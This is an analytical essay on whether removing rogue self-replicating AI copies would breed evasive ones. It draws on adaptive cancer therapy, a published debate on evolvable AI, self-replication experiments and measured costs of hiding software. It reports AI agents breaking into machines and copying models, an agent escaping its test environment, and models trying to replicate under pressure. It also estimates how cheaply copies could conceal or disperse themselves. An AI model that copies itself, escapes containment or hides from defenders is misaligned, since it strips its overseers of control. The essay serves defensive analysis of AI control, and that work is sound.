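The best-known evidence from patients is a pilot trial in prostate cancer that used a blood test to decide when to pause treatment. Zhang and colleagues enrolled 17 men whose cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. Abiraterone, a drug that blocks testosterone production, had lowered each man's level of prostate-specific antigen by at least half.

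The comparison group was 16 men who took abiraterone continuously at the same hospital during the same period. The researchers found them by searching patient records for men who met the trial's entry requirements, including the initial response, but had chosen standard treatment.

The median time before the cancer progressed was 33.5 months with adaptive treatment and 14.3 months with continuous treatment. Median survival was 58.5 months with adaptive treatment and 31.3 months with continuous treatment, and the hazard ratio for death was 0.41 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.83). By the time of the report, all 16 men in the comparison group had died. Seven of the 17 men in the trial were alive, and four were still cycling on and off abiraterone without progression after 53 to 70 months. On average, the men in the trial spent 46 per cent of their time off the drug.

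These differences are striking for a treatment that uses less of the same drug. But the men chose their own treatment, and those willing to join an experimental trial may have differed in unrecorded ways. The two groups had similar antigen levels and tumour grades at the start, which is reassuring, but with so few patients, a few unusual cases could change the medians considerably. Men in the trial also had more frequent blood tests.

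Randomised trials of intermittent hormone treatment, which also stops and restarts drugs, had found no advantage over continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues blame the design of those trials. Patients took the drugs for eight months before their first pause, and could pause only if their antigen had fallen to a very low level. Simulations suggest that by then too few sensitive cells were left to compete. This explanation is plausible, but testing it requires a new randomised trial.

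From the same simulations, the researchers concluded that they had overtreated many of their patients. They had waited for scans to confirm a response before stopping the drug, which sometimes kept men on it for weeks or months after the antigen had halved. In the simulations, stopping the drug late killed sensitive cells that would have held back the resistant ones, while restarting it late did little harm.

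Zhang and colleagues estimated the cost of resistance in these patients by fitting a model to antigen levels; nobody measured it directly. They took the growth rate of sensitive cells, 1.56 per cent a day, from the rise in antigen before treatment. They took the rate for resistant cells, 0.91 per cent a day, from the rise after continuous treatment had failed. The second rate is about 42 per cent lower, but the two come from different stages of the disease, so anything else that slowed the cancer in the meantime would look like a cost of resistance.

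The model also fitted best when each sensitive cell held back resistant cells about six times as strongly as another resistant cell did. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed a factor of two. In simulations, that factor stops resistant cells from increasing during a pause but does not reduce their number. With a factor of six, their number falls, and three or four well-timed cycles bring it close to zero. That would explain why the four men were still cycling. This result does not show that a cost of resistance caused the longer responses, because sensitive cells can delay resistant ones by taking up room even when resistance has no cost.

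### From cells to rogue copies

The corresponding argument about rogue AI is that hiding uses computing power, time or income that copies need to multiply, so evasive copies should multiply more slowly than detectable ones. When defenders take down few copies, evasive copies should lose more growth by hiding than they gain by avoiding removal, so detectable copies should outgrow them. If both also need the same machines or money, defenders could leave some detectable copies running to crowd out the evasive ones.

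Hiding plausibly uses up some of a copy's resources. Finding out how much requires measurements on software, since the amount can't be estimated from the energy a cell spends on its pumps.

Whether the loss slows copying depends on what limits copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy earns $100 a day, spends $80 on keeping itself running and saves $20 towards renting a machine for its next copy. If hiding costs $5 a day, the copy saves only $15 and copies itself 25 per cent less often, although hiding took just 5 per cent of its income. At $20 a day, it can't pay for any new copies. But a copy that runs on hijacked machines might spend most of its time searching for new ones to break into, so it could lose the same amount of computing power to hiding and still spread just as fast.

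The resistant ovarian cancer cells fell behind only when serum was scarce. Evasion may similarly hold back copies that barely break even but hardly affect those with resources to spare. This parallel is a reason to look for a disadvantage when resources are scarce, but it can't establish that one exists.

No one has observed detectable rogue copies outgrowing evasive ones. In the model's example of light takedown, with plenty of room to grow, they do so only if the evasion cost exceeds 0.13. Estimates from cancer fall on both sides of this figure, from no cost in one pair of breast cancer lines to 15 per cent in another and 42 per cent in the fitted model of prostate cancer. None of them can be used as a value for *c*, because the growth of cells and the copying of software depend on different things. They show that the cost can vary widely even among cancers, so a single measurement on one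 AI system would not establish the cost for others.

The relative numbers of each type, which Zhang and colleagues used for tumours, would be even less reliable evidence that evasion slows growth among rogue copies. A tumour grows for many generations before treatment, so a slower-growing type has time to become rarer. A young rogue population would consist mainly of copies of whichever system escaped. If that system did not try to hide, nearly all the copies would be detectable even if hiding did not slow growth.

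The co-culture experiment would transfer better to rogue AI. Researchers could run harmless stand-ins for the evasive and detectable variants on a sealed network with a fixed number of machines, remove no copies, and see whether the detectable variant's share rose. Repeating the test with machines to spare would show whether any disadvantage of evasion depends on machines being scarce.

The cancer experiments provide no evidence that rogue copies would compete. Neighbouring cells in a tumour share a blood supply, but two copies on servers in different countries may never need the same machine.

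The argument also assumes that detectable copies stay detectable. A similar assumption can fail in cells. Pasquier and colleagues found that in mixed cultures, resistant breast cancer cells passed working pumps to sensitive neighbours, which then began pumping out a test dye. Software is easier to pass on than a membrane pump, so evasive copies could give the means to hide to the detectable copies that defenders had spared to compete with them and hold them back.

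## The case that takedown breeds evasion, and the dispute over whether it has begun

The opposing case comes chiefly from *Evolvable AI*, which Müller and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They think any incomplete control of evolving AI is partly self-defeating. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, and the coauthors include Steels, an AI researcher, and Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist.

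The paper calls AI evolvable when its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Part of its evidence comes from digital evolution experiments, in which simple programs copy themselves inside a sealed computer environment. In one, Tierra, programs competed for memory and processing time over many generations with no one selecting among them. Boudry, who disputes much of the paper, agrees that such systems produce parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races.

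Tierra's programs were far simpler than any language model. The rabies virus is also very simple, yet it has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, its announcement of the paper. Müller and colleagues therefore think evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence.

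### Direction without size

The paper's warning that imperfect control favours escape is only about the direction of selection. The passage that Boudry quotes does not describe what an organism loses by escaping, and the paper's abstract gives no figure for that loss.

In the model of detectable and evasive copies, the claim means that *d*₁ is larger than *d*₂, which is true by definition whenever some copies hide better than others. Whether evasive copies gain share also depends on the evasion cost, *c*. Under the light takedown in the earlier example, a *c* above 0.30 outweighs the benefit of hiding however crowded the hosts are. Under the strong takedown, when copies have room to grow, *c* would have to reach about 0.65. The warning is therefore fairly likely to hold for harsh takedowns, but for mild ones it depends on *c*, which nobody has measured.

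The biological analogies don't settle the matter. One of them is the evolution of pesticide resistance, but pest control also inspired adaptive therapy, because resistant insects had a handicap that farmers could exploit.

Hendrycks made a broader evolutionary argument in 2023. Boudry and Friederich, who criticise it in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarise it as the claim that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection, which will tend to make them selfish and domineering. The selection pressure in that argument comes mainly from market competition, where nobody is hunting for copies, so it bears more on whether AI systems can evolve at all than on what a takedown would do to them.

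*The AI Risk Spectrum* is more specific about evasion, but it lists two other traits that should also spread: making money more efficiently and resisting interference. If hiding reduces a copy's income, there is a tradeoff between evasion and making money, and the survey does not address which trait would spread more.

### Why hiding might be cheap for software

The case for a low *c* rests on differences between programs and cells. Software has no metabolism that hiding could burden, and a program that behaves differently does not necessarily use more computing power. Instructions for a new behaviour also add almost nothing to a copy's size. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a page of instructions takes up a few kilobytes, so inheriting the page makes a copy no slower to transfer.

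Using the instructions may still put a copy at a significant disadvantage, especially if it hides by doing less or by spreading across poor hardware. The contrast with metabolism is most convincing for a copy that stays active and disguises what it does.

Another reason is that AI systems could change on purpose. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that evolvable AI could pass on traits acquired during use and improve itself by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful random mutations. A tumour gets whatever resistance happens to arise, even if it is wasteful, but an AI system that could compare several ways of hiding might choose the least wasteful. It would need to know how defenders were finding copies, though, and a copy that defenders have shut down can't tell other copies how it was found.

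Copies might also borrow the code they need. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from quite different bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. Müller and colleagues argue that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find and add the code. Borrowed code could spread evasion quickly, and might also make it less of a burden for the copies.

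Boudry and Friederich draw a different conclusion from the same two features. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In standard cases, small undirected changes pass from parent to offspring, so lineages form a branching tree. When AI systems share improvements freely, their lineages no longer form a clear tree, and natural selection explains less of what happens. It explains even less when changes are large and made with foresight.

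That is a fair point about evolution, but it offers defenders little reassurance, because if copies can design or borrow ways of hiding, evasion can spread even when takedown removes hardly anything. The population would then become harder to find mostly for reasons other than which copies were removed.

These considerations make a value of *c* near zero plausible for some kinds of hiding, but they don't provide an estimate of it. Similarly, a cell's energy budget makes a substantial fitness cost plausible for some kinds of drug resistance.

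### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that people still decide which AI systems reproduce. In biology, they say, the usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. Breeders can select dogs for obedience, and a dog that attacks people often has no more offspring. Such breeding meets the three minimal conditions for natural selection as fully as selection in the wild does, but it produces the opposite of selfishness. They accuse Hendrycks of starting from the minimal definition and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

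By that test, today's AI is domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality, as some people breed dogs for aggression.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with animals is too reassuring. Farmers have mostly bred for traits such as milk or fur colour, which don't affect whether the farmer can control the animal. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could erode control. Boudry answers that decades of selection for stronger chess programs have not made them harder to control. But in his paper with Friederich, he writes that such programs have narrow goals and no conception of what they are or how they interact with the world. He and Friederich also expect companies to have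 strong incentives to build systems with that understanding. Chess programs are therefore weak evidence about AI agents that could copy themselves.

The two sides also disagree about whether selection by many people at once still counts as breeding. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. Müller and colleagues say that when so many users, hobbyists and competitors select at once, the process looks more like ecology than breeding, and that some of them may select for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of people making separate choices. If criminals select AI systems for evasion, he says, then criminals have bred them. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, because an evasive variant is equally hard to find whether people bred it or takedowns selected for it. It matters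 more for forecasting, because people could deliberately breed an evasive variant before any rogue population existed.

A similar disagreement concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see such techniques as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores in coding tests that people chose.

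Boudry thinks it plausible that self-copying AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them, and that defenders would probably find it very hard to eliminate them all. He expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, in which a new virus gains a temporary advantage but defenders update their tools long before it has infected every computer. That contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt the feral ones.

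Defenders' record of responding to computer viruses is reassuring, but it applies only partly to rogue AI copies. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution, because they reproduce without mutation. Boudry mentions some that alter their own code, but a person has usually written the next important version. Rogue copies that could redesign themselves would not have to wait for a person to do it.

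An arms race is also compatible with the claim that takedown breeds evasion. Boudry argues that the outcome would not be the end of the world, but he accepts that each removal attempt favours the copies that are hardest to remove. He doesn't estimate how much hiding would disadvantage a copy either.

Boudry and Friederich also raise the possibility that AI systems that had escaped human control might not evolve blindly, because they could plan their own development. The word "breeding" tends to hide this possibility. Such copies might start hiding before any takedown had begun, in which case defenders would gain nothing by holding back to avoid selecting for evasion.

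### The July exchange

Boudry condensed his case into a commentary for PNAS. Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July 2026 that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a very complex system only by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

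In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also objects that the precautionary principle tends to ignore what people lose by forgoing a technology. He still supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

Their disagreement about deception bears more directly on hiding. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people, which could help it acquire the ability to replicate. Boudry replies that what looks like deception in a language model serves no interest of the model's own. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more offspring if it fools predators, but a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Takedown would create the link that Boudry says is missing, because rogue copies that fooled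 the defenders would leave more offspring.

The July reply argues that the threat is close, citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves. Müller and colleagues say this ability would allow a move to the ecosystem scenario.

### What the self-replication tests measured

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a single prompt to break into another machine on an isolated network and install a working copy of a model there. They built each target with one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. The table shows results for six of the ten models they tested. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

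| Model running the attempt | Total runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
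| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The models improved greatly between versions released less than a year apart. But only the Qwen models copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of Claude and GPT, so those models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how well it could set up another model on a machine it had broken into. To copy itself, it would first have had to obtain its own weights.

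The tests measured ability, since the researchers told the models what to do. Other work bears on whether models try to copy themselves without direct instructions. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who in 2025 reported a 70 per cent success rate for Qwen2.5-32B, though the agent had direct access to the target and did not have to break in.

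Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first generation, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third, excluding refusals. Each generation faced a different target, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse. For the later generations, the researchers usually restarted the experiment from a saved image of an earlier success.

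They also ran one chain without stepping in. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, with prepared targets in the United States, Finland and India. It installed a copy on the first target, that copy installed another, and so on for three generations. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per generation. The researchers then stopped the chain, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

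A generation time of under an hour can't be used to set the copying rate *r* in the model, because every target was vulnerable, undefended, equipped with a powerful graphics processor and at a known address. A rogue copy would have to find such machines itself while defenders tried to remove it.

### Whether selection has begun

Cadotte writes that evidence that a deployed population is undergoing autonomous Darwinian evolution, and not just copying itself, would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. Boudry sets a similar standard for deception. He would want to see deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness both inherited and useful to them in the environment where selection takes place.

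The three-generation chain does not meet this standard. Each copy inherited the weights, the supporting software and the original prompt, so the chain had descent and heredity. But the researchers gave each copy only one target, so no copy could leave more offspring than another, and nobody was removing copies.

The experiments did include a difference that copies could inherit and that might affect reproduction: the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried 22 versions, and some models often refused the task. In the unassisted chain, each copy passed its prompt on to the next. Nobody has run an experiment in which copies with different prompts spread side by side, but if they did, copies whose wording led to refusals would leave few descendants. The first trait to spread in a rogue population might therefore be a readiness to replicate, with evasion becoming important only once defenders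 began to remove copies.

An AI's escape from a test environment is not enough to show evolution either. One reader commenting on Boudry's essay cited a recent incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader took this as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident is evidence that containment can fail, but to count as evolution under Cadotte's criterion, it would also have to involve lineages that left more descendants because of an inherited trait.

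Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced selection among AI agents in a laboratory. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran the same Claude model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The agents answered an arithmetic question in every round. In one version of the market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a fragment of text) it wrote.

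Each agent started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, the researchers' program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded version of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts. At the start, the agents wrote an average of 309 tokens per question. An agent that kept this up would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth.

After 25 rounds, average use had fallen to 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 37 per cent to 10 per cent, although accuracy did not affect what agents earned in this market. Agents that wrote less reasoned less, and so made more mistakes. In a separate market that fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. Nobody told the agents how the payments worked or that they could go bankrupt, so they could not have been planning around the rules.

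The researchers also ran populations in which they removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents at random. Average token use in these populations rose from 310 to 383, a change too small to be statistically reliable with ten runs. Rewording the prompts did not by itself make agents write less, so the decline in the market came from selection. In eight of the ten market runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened with random removal. Part of that difference may come from choosing parents from only five agents, so the change in token use is better evidence of selection.

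This meets Cadotte's criterion inside a laboratory, but the agents did not copy themselves. People wrote the market rules, and a program removed and replaced the agents. The charge for tokens resembles a takedown that finds copies by how active they are, because both favour agents that do less. The survivors also lost an ability that nobody had selected against. The loss did not affect how many offspring an agent had in this market, so it does not count as an evasion cost here, but it would for rogue copies that needed accurate reasoning to earn money or find new hosts.

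The random-removal runs also show what evidence from a rogue population would have to rule out. Cadotte divides a change in how common a trait is into selection, which occurs because carriers of the trait leave more descendants, and transmission, which occurs because offspring differ from their parents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 rogue copies are evasive. Defenders remove half of the detectable copies and none of the evasive ones, leaving 450 detectable and 100 evasive, so the evasive share rises from 10 to 18 per cent. If 90 of the surviving detectable copies then make offspring that hide, and these offspring replace them, the share reaches 35 per cent. Selection by the takedown accounts for about a third of the total increase, and the altered offspring account for the rest. Defenders who saw only the first and last figures might wrongly attribute most of the increase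 to selection.

Telling these apart requires records of descent. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact AI agents keep lineage records for the prompts, memories and other parts that one agent can pass to the next. They also propose that developers assess five properties before release: the three conditions for natural selection, whether the system can create new instances of itself, and whether it can access an outside environment, for example through a web browser or cloud account.

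Their thresholds for release include no acquisition of cloud computing without human involvement and no unsupervised self-deployment. They also want variants that developers can sign and revoke, independent logs of risky actions, and shutdown tests specified in advance. They call for measurable thresholds, but several of these are prohibitions with no number attached. The thresholds would show whether a system had the ingredients of evolution, but a system could have all of them without any selection having occurred.

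No one would keep records of a copy's ancestry once it had gone rogue. Defenders would have to reconstruct it from the copies they captured, perhaps by comparing inherited prompts and adapters with the developer's files. If evasive lineages left more descendants on networks with strong takedown than on similar networks with weak takedown, that would be good evidence that takedown was selecting for evasion. But captured copies would under-represent evasive lineages, especially on networks where those lineages hid best.

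## What hiding costs in computing, activity and income

Nobody has measured the evasion cost, *c*, on a rogue AI. The closest experiment is in *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026), a single-author report not known to be peer reviewed. In that experiment, keeping quiet had a real cost for adaptive malware, but the surviving variant still completed its tasks. The other evidence comes from ordinary software that runs slowly, encrypts its work or runs in several places at once.

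Published slowdowns often need converting before they can be used as estimates of *c*, because some researchers divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. If the open system does 120 units of work in the time the hidden one does 100, they report a slowdown of 20 per cent. But the hidden system has lost 20 units out of 120, so *c* is 0.17.

All these conversions assume that copies multiply in proportion to the work they do. If they do, the results can be judged against the model's example of light takedown, in which evasive copies gain share at every stage if *c* is below 0.13 and lose share at every stage if *c* is above 0.30.

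### Doing less

Cryptojacking is the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency without their knowledge. It is a good test of how much income is lost by staying inactive, because a miner's income depends on how much it computes, and computing also exposes it to detection. *STRIKE* (2026), a survey of cybercrime, says that miners stay hidden to maximise their profit over time, and lists unusual processor activity, especially on idle machines, as a common sign of cryptojacking.

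The most useful figures date from 2018, when many websites ran cryptocurrency-mining scripts in their visitors' browsers. *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) found that a script's processor use rose linearly with its speed setting. The study did not measure income, but miners earn money for each calculation, so income should fall in about the same proportion as speed. If a copy's growth were proportional to its income, a copy running at half speed would then have a *c* of 0.5.

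Operators chose very different settings. Coinhive, a supplier of mining scripts, let them use the whole processor by default, but its example setting used 70 per cent (*c* = 0.3). *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) describes the choice as a balance between profit and stealth, though about 5 per cent of the mining sites it examined tried to use more processor cores than the visitor's machine had. Most of the scripts in *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) used only about 25 per cent of the processor (*c* = 0.75). Some of those operators may have chosen a low setting to avoid annoying visitors, who could see it as fair use of their hardware.

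Selection would not necessarily favour the same restraint in rogue copies, because a variant's share of a growing population depends on how fast it multiplies, whereas a miner's owner cares about total income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an active copy makes 0.07 new copies a day and has a 5 per cent daily chance of removal, while a quiet one makes a quarter as many and faces a quarter of the risk. Each leaves 1.4 offspring on average over its lifetime, but the active variant doubles in about 35 days and the quiet one in about 139. A miner that cut its daily income and risk to a quarter would still earn the same total on average, but the quiet variant would fall far behind the active one while the population had room to grow.

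Worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, don't need income. Their growth depends on how fast they find new machines. If copying takes almost no time, a worm that searches half as fast as another also spreads half as fast, so the slower worm's *c* is 0.5.

An AI copy is much larger than a typical worm. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, which would take 72 minutes to transfer at 100 megabits a second. If a fast search takes an hour and a slow one takes two, a generation lengthens from 132 minutes to 192, and *c* is 0.31. The slow search delays the AI copy proportionally less than the worm because the transfer takes the same time either way.

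A cautious program can also skip hosts. Herzog, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Evasive Windows Malware*, studied malware that stays inactive on machines where it finds signs of security software. If such a program depended on finding hosts and skipped 40 per cent of those it found, its *c* would be 0.4. The study does not estimate what share real malware skips.

Herzog and colleagues also tested whether defenders could increase that loss by making unprotected machines look protected. They reported that this worked against 14 of 18 malware samples. But all 14 shared a significant part of their code, and the method failed or crashed on the four that did not, so the result is weak evidence about malware in general. It suggests that defenders can influence *c*, at least for this kind of evasion.

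### Concealing the work

A company that rents out computers could in principle read whatever its customers run on them. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting data in memory and as it moves between chips. Because it is a legitimate product, researchers have measured its effect on language models in some detail. The encryption hides what a machine is running but not that the machine is busy, so these measurements show the overhead of keeping the work's content secret, not the overhead of going unnoticed.

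*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, produced 1,459 tokens a second normally and 1,239 in confidential mode, a *c* of 0.15. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, the rate fell from 994 to 820, a *c* of 0.17. In tests that kept a constant number of requests in progress, *c* was between 0.10 and 0.17, and the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

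The earlier *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect of size, with an overhead below 7 per cent for most queries and close to zero for larger models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software settings, memory and the way a system groups requests, as well as model size, could have contributed to the difference they saw.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, offer an explanation for such wide variation. They ran models with and without confidential mode on one machine with eight newer GPUs. Confidential mode barely slowed calculation within the chips, but it did slow communication. Each instruction to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5, and the GPUs had to encrypt the data they exchanged.

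The effect therefore depends on how often the software communicates with the GPU. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sent a GPU about 181 separate instructions for each step of text generation. In confidential mode, each step took 2.41 times as long, which gives a *c* of 0.58. When the program bundled the instructions, each step took 1.04 times as long, which gives a *c* of 0.03.

The real models varied in the same way, losing only 1 to 3 per cent of their speed with well-configured software but 30 to 40 per cent with the software as supplied. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 per cent because the GPUs had to exchange so much data. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low figures, although they also published the high ones.

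Losses are larger when a system keeps changing models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of a GPU's memory. The unprotected system did 45 to 70 per cent more work than the protected one, so *c* was between 0.31 and 0.41. They attribute most of the difference to encrypting and decrypting each model as it loads.

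Every new copy has to load a model, but loading can be quick even when the transfer is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a GPU at about 10 gigabytes a second, and at that speed a 54-gigabyte model loads in under six seconds. That delay would be negligible for a copy that loaded once and then ran for days.

### Spreading over many small hosts

A model too large for any one machine can run on several, each holding some of its layers. But the machines must then pass intermediate results from one to the next for every token, and over the internet this can take longer than the calculation.

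Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, measured the slowdown. They ran models on machines joined by a fast network of 45 gigabits a second, then slowed the links to between 500 and 20 megabits a second, the range they give for home connections. The table converts their results for three models into *c*, with the fast network as the baseline.

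| Link speed | Falcon-7B, 2 GPUs | Falcon-40B, 3 GPUs | Mixtral-8×7B, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Mbit/s | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 250 Mbit/s | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 125 Mbit/s | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 20 Mbit/s | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The loss grows with the number of GPUs, though the models also differ in other ways. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to use as few machines per model as possible, because each extra machine adds a delay that outweighs the benefit of sharing the calculation.

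Better software recovers some of the loss. Chen and colleagues raised the speed of LLaMA-30B on the slowest links from about 38 tokens a second to 67 by compressing the data and overlapping calculation with transmission. Their best result for that model on the fast network was 117 tokens a second, so *c* was still about 0.43.

Long delays are easier to overcome than slow links. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DeServe*, ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on machines in the eastern and western United States, with a network delay of 58 milliseconds. With ordinary software, output fell from 89.1 tokens a second in one location to 37.3 across the country, a *c* of 0.58. When the software gave each machine other requests to process while it waited, output fell only from 445 to 434, a *c* of 0.02. With that software, even a simulated delay of 256 milliseconds made almost no difference.

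This solution needs a large supply of separate requests. In one of the *DeServe* tests, a step of text generation took 67 milliseconds for a single request and 89 milliseconds for 128 requests together, so a busy system loses little time by grouping them. A rogue copy serving many customers could fill its waiting time in the same way, but one working through a single task, where each step depends on the last, would have nothing else to do while it waited.

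These experiments probably understate the loss compared with a single server, because their baselines were separate machines on a fast network. In the *DeServe* tests, ordinary software produced 253 tokens a second when machines in one location worked on each layer together, nearly three times as many as when each machine held different layers. The faster arrangement did not work with machines spread across the country. Compared with that faster baseline, ordinary software on dispersed machines has a *c* of 0.85.

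The hosts in these studies were also far more powerful than the television boxes that Zhou and Freeman considered. If each box could spare one gigabyte of memory, a 54-gigabyte model would need 54 boxes, and a delay of 30 milliseconds between boxes would add 1.6 seconds to every token. A population could avoid this delay by running a much smaller model entirely on each box, but that model would be less capable.

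### Giving up income

A copy that earns money has to deal with people and companies, and the best-paid work may require the most dealings. It might need customers, payment accounts, rented computers and access to a more capable model, and each of these leaves records with someone else.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues asked in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in security, AI and investigation, who were most confident in monitoring traffic to the companies that run advanced models for others. Only a few companies do this, and an AI agent that relies on their models must send its requests to one of them. Unusual bills and purchases of computing power would provide further evidence.

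A copy that ran its own weights on hijacked machines would avoid most of those records, and Bollinger and colleagues agree that outsiders can see less when an AI runs locally. But the copy would have to do without the better models and rented hardware, and any work that depended on them. Evasive copies could plausibly earn less as a result, but this is based on expert judgement about traces, and no one seems to have measured the difference in income.

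Cryptocurrency mining shows how little an inconspicuous activity can earn. Coinhive's developers estimated that a website with 10 to 20 active miners would earn about $101 a month, or roughly $5 to $10 per miner. At a quarter of full speed, each miner would earn $1.25 to $2.50 a month. These figures are based on 2018 cryptocurrency prices and ordinary home computers, so they don't indicate what an AI system could earn.

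### The figures against the thresholds

The table below compares the main results with the thresholds for light takedown. The last column shows which variant would gain share if growth followed the amount of work done.

| Form of evasion | Stand-in | Rough *c* | Favoured under light takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing less | Mining script at 70% of the processor | 0.30 | On the upper threshold |
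| Doing less | Any program at half speed | 0.50 | Detectable |
| Doing less | Mining script at 25% of the processor | 0.75 | Detectable |
| Concealing | Newer GPUs, well-configured software | 0.01–0.03 | Evasive |
| Concealing | Newer GPUs, training | 0.10–0.13 | Evasive |
| Concealing | Older GPU, smaller and larger model | 0.15–0.17 | Depends on crowding |
| Concealing | Newer GPUs, software as supplied | 0.30–0.40 | Detectable |
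| Concealing | Older GPU, frequent model changes | 0.31–0.41 | Detectable |
| Spreading | Two distant sites, software built for delay | 0.02 | Evasive |
| Spreading | Falcon-40B on 500 Mbit/s links | 0.12 | Evasive, narrowly |
| Spreading | Falcon-40B on 20 Mbit/s links | 0.55 | Detectable |
| Spreading | Two distant sites, ordinary software | 0.58 | Detectable |
| Giving up income | None found | Unknown | Unknown |

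A copy that hides by doing less consistently loses a lot, which fits the argument from cancer that hiding reduces growth. Concealment and dispersal can cause almost no losses, which supports the opposing view, but only with software designed to keep losses down. With ordinary software, the losses from either can be large enough to favour detectable copies.

When takedown is strong and copies have room to grow, the threshold is about 0.65, and only the mining script using 25 per cent of the processor would still give detectable copies an advantage.

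These comparisons assume that hiding cuts the takedown rate to a tenth. None of the benchmarks measured how much harder the software became to find or remove, and the thresholds depend on that as much as on *c*. If hiding only halved the rate under light takedown, the thresholds would fall from 0.13 and 0.30 to 0.07 and 0.17, and the overhead of concealment on the older GPU would be close to the upper threshold. Hiding with a low overhead can therefore still leave a copy worse off if it doesn't reduce takedowns enough.

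A copy may also hide in several ways at once. If it ran at half speed and used 15 per cent of its remaining capacity for concealment, it would do 42.5 per cent as much work as an open copy, so its combined *c* would be about 0.58.

### When computing power does not limit growth

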